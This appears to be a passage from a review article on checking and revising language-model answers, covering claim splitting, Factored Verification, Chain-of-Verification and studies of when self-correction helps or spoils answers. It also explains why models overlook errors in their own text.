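How much computation splitting takes depends mostly on whether each claim needs its own call to the verifier. In Tang and colleagues' example, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 small claims, so checking each claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 separate judgements. Splitting within a single call takes much less. In Zhang's ASQA test, splitting the answer added 65 to 81 tokens to calls that averaged 410 to 507 tokens with the rubric. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than the rubric. But a single call can't include a new search for each claim, so it suits checks where the model already has the source.

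The extra work of splitting is easiest to justify when a text makes several claims and the verifier tends to overlook some of them. Magomere and colleagues found that when their splitter left a statement with several parts whole, their verifier sometimes accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts. Splitting can fix that error if the claims keep their meaning and the system can find the right evidence for each. Results from Hu and colleagues and from Akhter and colleagues suggest leaving the text whole if every claim comes with the same documents or the text is a single short sentence.

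The best design also depends on which errors matter to the developer. Splitting the answer suits finding false or unsupported statements, and splitting a reference suits finding omissions, provided the reference contains only what a good answer needs. If both kinds of error matter equally, Zhang's rubric is a sensible starting point because it did fairly well on all three datasets and was the cheapest design on two.

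Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the newest judges in these comparisons, are older than the Claude 5.5 models that Han and Kim tested as judges. Hu and colleagues' formulas imply that splitting helps less as verifiers get better at handling several facts at once. But better models should also split texts more carefully and find better evidence, which would reduce the noise. Opus 4.6, the most accurate judge on ASQA, lost the least from splitting the answer, but it still lost 7.25 points. Developers who use newer models will need to test checking with and without splitting on a few hundred of their own labelled examples, tuning the cut-off separately for each.

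Even when splitting doesn't improve the verdict, it can show which claim is wrong. A system could judge every answer whole and split only those it rejects, so that a person or a model knows what to correct. This would avoid most of the extra computation, but it would not catch errors that the first check missed.

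## Revising an answer after checking it

After a check flags a claim, the system can delete it, replace it with wording from the source, or have a model rewrite it. Each of these edits can fix a real error, but after a false alarm it removes or alters a true statement. Suppose an answer correctly says that the library's reading room seats 120, but the verifier misreads the library's notice, takes the old figure of 80 for the current one, and flags the claim. The model then changes 120 to 80, which makes the claim false, and the verifier will accept the new figure if it misreads the notice the same way again.

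Revision therefore raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the balance as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

Here *A* is the share of answers that were right before revision, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. But about 89% of its answers had been right, so it fixed 122 and spoiled 159, and accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. The more accurate the first answers are, the smaller the share of right answers that revision can spoil before accuracy falls. If a model is right 95% of the time and fixes half its errors, that limit is about 2.6%.

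### Factored Verification

George and Stuhlmüller developed Factored Verification in 2023 at Elicit, a company that makes a research assistant. They first tested how well it detects errors, using the summarisation part of the HaluEval benchmark, where each document comes with two summaries and one of them contains a subtle hallucination. The method works as follows:

1. A model lists the claims in the summary.
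2. A separate call judges each claim against the document. GPT-4's score is the probability it gives to "Yes". ChatGPT did not provide probabilities, so it quotes the document, reasons about the claim and answers yes or no, which counts as 1 or 0.
3. The system multiplies the scores.
4. It compares the product with a cut-off, θ, chosen using 1,000 other examples.

The paper states the last rule backwards. It labels a summary hallucinated when the product is greater than θ, but the label should apply when the product is below θ.

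The table shows accuracy on 4,000 test items.

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| Listing and checking claims in one prompt | 63.3% | Not reported |
| A separate call for each claim | 71.2% | 76.2% |

Most of ChatGPT's improvement came from the separate calls, since listing the claims within one prompt added only about two points. GPT-4 gained 0.7 points, which could be chance. This difference fits Hu and colleagues' later finding that splitting helps weak verifiers most. HaluEval's unchecked "faithful" labels also make these scores less reliable.

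For the revision experiment, George and Stuhlmüller took 200 search queries from Elicit, each with the abstracts of eight papers, and had models write summaries with citations. To save computation, they treated each sentence as a claim and checked only sentences with citations, using only the abstracts cited. For each sentence, a model wrote a critique and decided whether the abstracts supported the sentence, counting partial support as "no". The system then collected the critiques of the unsupported sentences and prompted the model to correct those points and keep everything else the same. If the check found no errors, the system did not revise the summary. George and Stuhlmüller explain in a post on Elicit's website that this stops the model from "correcting" true statements.

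For comparison, GPT-4 also did an unstructured self-critique, in which it commented on its whole summary and then revised it. The average number of detected hallucinations rose 37%, from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary. When the critiques covered single sentences, GPT-4's average fell from 1.26 to 0.69.

That contrast doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. The prompt for the unstructured critique called for "a VERY harsh long and detailed piece of feedback", which encourages the model to criticize correct sentences. It also had no step for leaving an error-free summary unchanged. A calmer prompt that allowed the model to find no errors might have done less damage, even without splitting.

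Many of the errors GPT-4 found were subtle. Some summaries cited two abstracts for a claim that only one supported, or slightly exaggerated a paper's findings. Others implied a link between two independent findings, or presented a study's purpose as its result. For example, one abstract said the study would investigate whether certain family doctors got shorter waiting times for their patients, and the summary stated that they had. In a small sample, human reviewers at first missed more than half of the genuine hallucinations and found them only after reading the model's reasoning.

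### Who scored the revisions

The two starting figures for GPT-4 differ because they come from different sets of judges. The 1.55 matches the result with GPT-4 as the only judge, while the paper describes the 1.26 as an average over GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The two judges' figures in its appendix, 1.55 and 0.84, average 1.20, so the paper may contain a small mistake. With GPT-4 as writer, critic and judge, the sentence-by-sentence method lowered the count from 1.55 to 0.51. This is the fairer comparison with the rise to 2.13.

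But a model will tend to give high scores to revisions based on its own critiques. George and Stuhlmüller also tried other combinations of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and their appendix shows how much this matters.

| Writer | Critic | Judge | Hallucinations before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 0.51 | −67% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.37 | −56% |
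| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −49% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.66 | −32% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 1.19 | −23% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.85 | −12% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.98 | +10% |

Every combination where the critic was also the judge shows a larger improvement than any combination with a separate judge. Revision probably removed some errors, since two of the three results with a separate judge improved, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than the main figures make it look.

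False alarms add to the uncertainty. George and Stuhlmüller agreed with only 66% of GPT-4's flags, so they multiplied all the counts by two thirds. This lowered the count before revision from 1.26 to 0.84 and the count after revision from 0.69 to 0.46. The adjustment assumes that false alarms made up the same share of flags before and after revision, which they did not test. If the model rewrites a true sentence until GPT-4 stops flagging it, the count falls even though no error was removed. They also did not measure how many true sentences the revisions damaged.

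### Checking without seeing the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduces a similar method for answers written from memory. The model writes a draft, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In the paper's example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model writes a question about where Clinton was born, answers Chicago, and leaves her out of the final list.

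The model can catch this error because it often knows facts that it gets wrong in a long answer. When Llama 65B was asked to list people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. This advantage shrinks if the model can see its draft, because models tend to repeat what they have just written. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore varied what the model could see while answering the check questions.

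| What the model sees while answering | Correct names in lists | Supported facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 17% | 55.9% |
| The draft and all the questions | 29% | 60.8% |
| All the questions, without the draft | 36% | Not reported |
| One question at a time, without the draft | 32% | 63.7% |
| As above, then a separate comparison with the draft | Not reported | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped in both tasks, but asking the questions one at a time gave no further benefit on the lists. The largest gain on biographies came from adding a step that compared each answer with the draft. On a harder set of lists, open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, which repeat the doubtful claim to the model. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with such claims whether or not they were true.

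The revisions also removed correct material. With the draft hidden, the number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about a third. The biographies lost relatively little correct material. They shrank from 16.6 to 12.3 facts on average, but multiplying these counts by the scores in the table suggests that supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

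George and Stuhlmüller call the two methods effectively the same, but their verifier has to see the claim to compare it with an abstract. The case for hiding the draft is strongest when the model has no source, because the draft is then the only text it can copy an answer from.

### Revising without new evidence

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can improve an answer by reviewing it without any source, tool or hint. The model answered a question, criticised its answer, and answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

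Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, because the model revised only wrong answers and so couldn't replace a right one. Without the correct answers, the models had to judge for themselves whether they were right, and Huang and colleagues concluded that they couldn't do this reliably. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions were also often plausible, so a request to reconsider could push the model towards one of them.

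Another reported gain came from a weak first prompt. On a task that involved writing sentences with a given set of concepts, self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0% with the original prompts. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements fully in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that any study of whether revision works should start from the best answer the model could have given with the same information. Otherwise, the second attempt may succeed only because it had better instructions or a document that the first one lacked. They found no earlier work that met this standard and showed success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model. Revision did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale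 training for it, or on tasks that were unusually easy to check in parts, such as the lists in Chain-of-Verification. They concluded that the main difficulty was finding the errors, not fixing them.

Later results support that diagnosis. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, maths and the humanities, and scored the answers with checklists. When left to improve their answers over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which checklist items it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. A model checking its own work has no such list, so the second result shows how well models can follow corrections rather than correct themselves.

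Huang and colleagues' broader claim that unaided revision makes reasoning worse no longer holds as a general rule. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that unaided revision improved the combined results of five newer models on every benchmark they tried. The table gives some of their results, showing the answers that revision fixed and those it spoiled as shares of all questions.

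| Model | Task | Accuracy before | After | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logical formulas (SAT) | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Reasoning, open answers | 35.3% | 47.0% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert-level, multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

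In the first task, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On the reasoning benchmark, gains were also larger for the types of question that two judge models rated as easier to verify. But the small changes in the last two rows hide many correct answers that became wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its correct multiple-choice answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 27%. Huang and colleagues' explanation still fits, since revision remains risky where a model has trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

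Tianzhu Zhang's tests of 29 open-weight models also gave mixed results. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about causes. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest maths gain in the published transition counts, 25.5 points, but it started from 17.4%, far below its usual score on the test, so much of the gain may reflect a poor first attempt. Five revision prompts all lowered average accuracy on BoolQ across 11 models. A neutral prompt did the least harm, while prompts that pushed harder for a change spoiled more answers than they fixed. The "VERY harsh" critique in George and Stuhlmüller's baseline may have had a similar effect.

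### Damage to true statements when a source is available

A verifier can still raise false alarms when it has a source to compare claims with. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, which examined every claim that its system initially flagged as contradicting the guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and compared them with retrieved guideline passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix any rejected claims, for up to three rounds. Running this three times with each of four search set-ups produced 1,920 final answers.

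Of the 606 flags, 284 (47%) correctly identified hallucinations. Another 235 were verifier errors, because the claim agreed with the guidelines. The other 87 were for claims that followed a different source or another version of a guideline. Many flags concerned the same claim in different runs, so the researchers also traced what happened to each distinct claim.

| Outcome | 59 hallucinated claims | 75 correct claims wrongly flagged |
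|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened or narrowed | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

One in five wrongly flagged claims became an error. The rewriter was told to fix a problem that did not exist, so it introduced a mistake, made the claim vaguer until the verifier accepted it, or used up its three rounds. Of the genuine errors the researchers counted in the final answers, 35% came from the correction step.

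Even so, the system removed far more errors than it added, and only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error by the study's count. That count covers only claims the verifier still flagged at the end, so it leaves out the small share of accepted claims that were also wrong. The system also fails Kamoi and colleagues' test of a fair starting point, because GPT-5.4 wrote its first answers without the guidelines. Giving it the relevant passages at the start might have prevented many of the errors.

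False alarms were at least as common here as in George and Stuhlmüller's work three years earlier. But the verifier here was a small model and the guidelines contain many similar-looking thresholds, so comparing the two rates can't show whether verifiers in general have improved.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of repairing a flagged claim. They used 916 answers that a detector had flagged and a verifier that caught 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of its flags were correct. Two judge models then looked for unsupported content in the repaired answers. (A third judge put the repairs in the same order but found fault with nearly every answer.)

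| Repair | Claims kept | Answers faulted by Qwen | Answers faulted by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text, or else delete it | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, or else replace or delete it | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Deletion looks best if you count only the remaining errors, but it discards the most text. One claim gave an unsupported date for an arrest and a supported possible prison sentence of 15 years. Deletion removed both, while the rewrite kept the prison term and dropped the date. But keeping more text isn't always better. In another case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a source sentence about its menu. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting both the newly supported claims and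 how much of the original supported content remained.

Human annotators had found nothing unsupported in 176 of the 916 answers, but the system edited 83.5% of those 176. The detector had not flagged another 1,581 clean answers, so the system changed about 8% of all the clean answers in the test set. Some of those edits may have removed errors that the annotators had missed. The judges' verdicts can't show whether this happened, because even before any repair the judges found fault with most of the answers that people had marked clean.

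Rewriting can also damage text that no check has flagged. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. When a user asked for a specific change to the content or format, the agents usually made it but often lost or weakened material elsewhere. When the request was only to change the format, scores fell for 14% to 28% of the points the report had previously covered. Some of that drop could be noise in the judge's scoring.

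Chen and colleagues also simply asked the agents to reflect on their reports and revise them. For all four agents whose citations they could assess, the share of cited claims that the sources supported then fell on all three sets of questions. It fell by 2 to 10 points for three agents and by 56 to 67 points for Perplexity's. George and Stuhlmüller found that an unspecific self-critique can add unsupported claims, and these results suggest that this seems to hold for newer systems, at least for long reports with citations.

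### Limiting the damage

Asking a second verifier before making an edit can prevent some harmful edits. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 judged the 606 flagged claims again, using the same passages. It rejected 82% of the genuine hallucinations but also 48% of the claims that the first verifier had wrongly flagged. Editing only the claims that both models rejected would have raised the share of genuine hallucinations among flagged claims from 47% to 61%, but it would have left 50 of the 284 hallucinations in place. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have failed to recognize some of its own errors.

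A prompt can also let the reviser reject a flag. The prompts in the cardiology study and in Factored Verification instruct the model to fix every problem on the list. A prompt in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) instructs it to re-examine each flagged claim first. The model should correct the claim if the input contradicts it, keep it if the input supports it, and remove it if neither applies and no supported replacement exists. The prompt also forbids adding new facts and allows changes to unflagged claims only where they are needed to keep the text coherent. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) similarly has a model revise the flagged parts of a summary while preserving supported content, then runs the detector again.

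Some safeguards don't depend on the model following instructions. Mulakkayala and colleagues rejected any rewrite containing a number, date or name that was absent from the source, and had the verifier check the remaining rewrites again. Only 913 of 1,686 proposed rewrites passed. The source comparison would not catch a rewrite that changed the library's 120 seats to 80, because 80 also appears in the notice.

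A developer can also predict which answers are worth revising. Tianzhu Zhang trained small classifiers to do this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer, and 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. But for a Qwen3 coding model on the questions about causes, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. These results are exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the test questions were kept separate from the data used to build every classifier.

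## Why a model overlooks errors in its own answers

Models often miss their own errors when they check an answer, and revision can fix only the errors that a check finds. A model may rely on the same false information when it checks an answer as when it wrote it. It may be less critical of text presented as its own. It may also never examine a claim because the answer looks complete. These causes need different remedies. For instance, moving an answer to a fresh session hides who wrote it but doesn't correct the false information.

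### When the model believes the error

Some errors are slips. A model that can compare 120 with 80 may still write "twice as many", and it will probably notice the mistake when it checks the sum. Other errors are misconceptions, which the model would repeat however often someone asked. If its training left it with the idea that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, the same idea will lead it to approve the claim. ("Belief" here means only that the model tends both to produce a claim and to accept it.)

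Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a self-check catches 80% of slips but only 20% of misconceptions. The number of errors it misses depends on the mix, ranging from 4 if all 20 are slips to 16 if all are misconceptions.

| Wrong answers before the check | Slips missed | Misconceptions missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 slips | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 slips, 10 misconceptions | 2 | 8 | 10 |
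| 20 misconceptions | 0 | 16 | 16 |

In the mixed case, misconceptions make up half of the errors before the check and four fifths of those left after it. A second run would leave about seven errors if the two runs missed errors independently, and probably more, because the same mistaken belief would mislead both. A developer who tests the check only on planted arithmetic mistakes might expect one run to leave four errors, when it would leave ten.

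*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares self-checks on two multiple-choice tests that should differ in this way. ARC-Challenge has hard science questions, where faulty reasoning may cause many of the errors, while TruthfulQA targets misconceptions. Each model chose an answer, then was given the question with that answer and judged whether the answer was correct. The paper converted the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" into a confidence score in the same way as the yes-or-no score for single claims.

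Phalod compared it with a score that needs no second call to the model. This score is based on how probable the model found the chosen option, averaged over the option's tokens (the word pieces a model processes). The table gives AUROC for both scores.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, average probability | ARC-Challenge, self-check | TruthfulQA, average probability | TruthfulQA, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
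| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.363 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, self-checking helped greatly on the science questions but only a little on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where it made three of the five models worse. TinyLlama's 0.363 means that a random wrong answer got a higher score than a random correct one about 64% of the time. Describing the task as an audit in the prompt raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620.

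The difference is larger for a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low. If at most 10% of its answers may be wrong, Qwen2.5 7B's self-check would let it answer 46.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 0.3% of the TruthfulQA questions. Using an option's total log-probability instead would let it answer 11.8% of the TruthfulQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.742. The comparison isn't exact, because the total score also picks the options it is tested on, and it favours short ones. But the total score comes from the same step that chooses the answer, so a self-check that performs no better is hard to justify.

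These results fit the idea of shared belief but do not prove it. The two tests differ in many ways besides the kind of error, and Phalod presents the explanation as an interpretation. The models did not write their answers freely, because a scoring rule chose them. Under that rule, Qwen2.5 7B was right on only 60.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions, and some of the errors it later caught may have come from the rule rather than its own reasoning. Above all, the models were small, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The larger of the two Qwen models checked itself better on both tests, so a much larger model might do better still.

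### When the error is in the model's own text

Models also seem to rate their own output above comparable text from other sources. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, for this finding. This preference doesn't show that authorship itself makes a model miss errors, because a model would also rate its answers highly if it held the beliefs behind them. An experiment can separate the two explanations only by keeping the error the same and changing who appears to have made it.

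Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this by placing identical errors in two positions. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already begins "The answer is 3", so the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. The test contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths solutions with planted errors, and 448 maths solutions with errors that models had really made. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

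blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model ends up with the right answer. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 99.7% when the error was the user's and 42.7% when it was in the model's own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%. A blind spot of 0% means that accuracy was the same in both cases, and 100% means that the model corrected only the user's errors.

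The formula is a ratio, so it can make a small gap look large. On the hardest maths set, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 38.2% and 8.0%. This gives a blind spot of 78.9%, but the gap is only about 30 percentage points, compared with 57 for Sonnet 4 on the trivial questions.

Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors, since they did so when the user appeared to have made them. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the school maths problems, it raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% the models reached when the errors appeared to be the user's.

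Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might mark a correction. In two large datasets of reasoning written by models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning cut its blind spot by 76.0%, even though few of the examples were about maths. Models trained for long reasoning had a small or even negative blind spot. A negative blind spot means that a model recovered more often from errors in its own replies than from errors elsewhere.

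Tsui also measured how the internal activations of two small models differed between a user's error and the model's own, then shifted the activations towards the pattern for a user's error while the model was processing its own. On the school maths problems, this raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a shift in a random direction had little effect. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in the same direction, so it probably works in some other way.

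This is strong evidence that an error's position affects whether a model corrects it, but weaker evidence about self-evaluation. Nobody asked the models to check their own replies for errors. A model that has just written "The answer is 3" may stop there, whereas it always has to respond to a user's message. The models also hadn't written most of the errors attributed to them. Tsui therefore makes claims about conversational role, not authorship, and notes that the design can't separate the effect of role from the effect of the text's position in the conversation.

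Tsui also tested errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. This is a minimum estimate of the share they could have corrected with the knowledge they had. The models failed to correct the rest whether the errors seemed to be their own or the user's, which suggests that missing or mistaken knowledge matters more than authorship for these models' ordinary errors. The 64.5% figure does not measure the share of its own errors that a model overlooks.

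*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* proposes a mathematical explanation. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, represent the way an error spreads through a model's calculations as a matrix. Its spectral radius, ρ, shows whether repeated application makes a disturbance grow or shrink. They argue that a blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" works if its effect on the activations exceeds

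(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This is at best a hypothesis. The argument assumes that an error in the model's reply disturbs its calculations while a user's error enters as ordinary text, but in Tsui's test both enter as ordinary text. The proof of the threshold derives that the effect must be smaller than this value, then concludes that it must be larger. Petrova and Vejsiu also say that the threshold is meaningless for models with a ρ of 1 or more until further training lowers ρ, yet "Wait" works on such models without further training. To match Tsui's result, they assume a ρ of 0.95, although their own estimates for two ordinary models are 1.22 and 1.31.

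### Moving the check to a fresh session

If the earlier conversation makes a model less critical, a developer can copy the answer into a new session and ask for a review. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The model reviewed each piece under four conditions, and Song scored the reviews using F1, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms.

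| Type of review | What the reviewer sees | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished piece | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Separate session with the original request | The request and the piece | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a single same-session review (p = 0.26). The fresh-session review found slightly fewer errors than the single same-session review but raised fewer false alarms. All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors, although the automatic matching of reports to errors may have failed to count some correct findings.

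In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Those advantages came mainly from the first of three runs. Song later excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, which left their origin uncertain. With that run included, all three differences would have been statistically significant. The reviews were also in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one, so the session alone may not explain even the remaining difference.

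A second review in a fresh session is easy to run and sensible, but there is only weak evidence that it helps a model catch errors it would otherwise miss. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* found little difference between a model judging an answer it had just written and one acting as an outside judge. In a new session, the model may also recognise its own style, and it will still rely on the same learned information.

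### When nothing prompts a check

A gap in an answer is easier to notice than a plausible detail that fills it. Suppose a model writes in a draft about the Harlow Street library that the town paid half the cost of the renovation, a detail that isn't in the notice. If the model is then asked how much the town paid, it may halve the $4 million cost and answer $2 million. If the draft had left out the town's share, the model couldn't have calculated an amount and might have replied that the notice doesn't include it.

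In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested this behaviour by adding unsupported premises to school maths problems. One problem gave no prices. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model answered that the problem contained no financial information. When the question added that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model calculated 14 × $3 = $42 without comment. The problem supported neither premise, but only the price could be used to calculate a total.

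The table shows how often four models responded that they could not answer from the information given when the premise was about a person in the problem.

| Model | Premise useless for the calculation | Premise usable in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.7% | 78.7% |

Models objected to a premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when it was usable. This range covers both these tests and a second set with premises about people who weren't in the problem. The gap was smaller for the larger model in each family but never disappeared.

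Accepting the premise may be reasonable. "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3" sounds like a request to assume the price, and people normally accept such assumptions in conversation. The instructions never told the models to reject information that was missing from the problem. Madiraju therefore concludes only that models are less likely to question whether material is supported when they can use it, not that they failed a requested check. Accepting a premise is riskier when it comes from a search result or another program, which has no authority to set the terms of the question. In a related test on reading passages, some models also attributed the invented premise to the passage, which goes beyond accepting an assumption.

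Another experiment is less open to this objection because it used false values, not just unsupported ones. Madiraju took worked solutions and either deleted an intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one. When the change came late in the solution, Gemma 4 E2B still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% of the time after a replacement. The model flagged wrong numbers only 34% of the time, even though the original problem contained everything needed to spot them. These results come from one small model, so larger ones may recover more often.

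The pattern changed when models judged a finished solution. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step, the opposite of what Madiraju had predicted. The three smaller judges showed no difference between the two. Passing a solution with a missing step can be defensible, because the models were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader could often infer the step. But the largest judge also missed about 70% of the invented facts. The main experiment may therefore better explain how a model builds on an unsupported detail than why a later, explicit check passes it.

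Telling a model to check its inputs doesn't necessarily help. Madiraju had Gemma 4 E2B label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. The test used one prompt and one model, so it shows only that a simple instruction can make results worse.

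A review can miss an error because it never checks the part that contains it, as happened with the draft of Song's paper. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 problems, including mismatched numbers, but missed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Another session found these errors when it concentrated on the references. A general reviewer has little reason to look up a reference that is complete and correctly formatted. A claim-by-claim check can help because it makes the verifier consider every claim, including those that look finished.

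### Longer answers and different tasks

Errors are harder to detect in long answers, even with methods that don't ask the model for a verdict. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods on names, dates and other specific details. One was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.938 on short trivia answers, 0.742 on long factual answers and 0.665 on long medical answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.842, 0.712 and 0.647.

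In a long answer, a model has many reasonable ways to continue a sentence, so its uncertainty about the next word is a weaker sign of whether the fact is right. A verdict on the whole answer also has to cover many correct and incorrect details. Fadeeva and colleagues found that a small model performed near chance when judging its own long answers, which suggests that self-evaluation has similar trouble, though their test used different data.

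A model may still contain the information needed to detect an error it overlooks. Obeso and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to recognise hallucinated details from a model's activations. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.867 on the long factual answers. Some overlooked errors are therefore probably not firm misconceptions, because the activations behind an invented name differ measurably from those behind a correct one, even though the answer doesn't show the difference.

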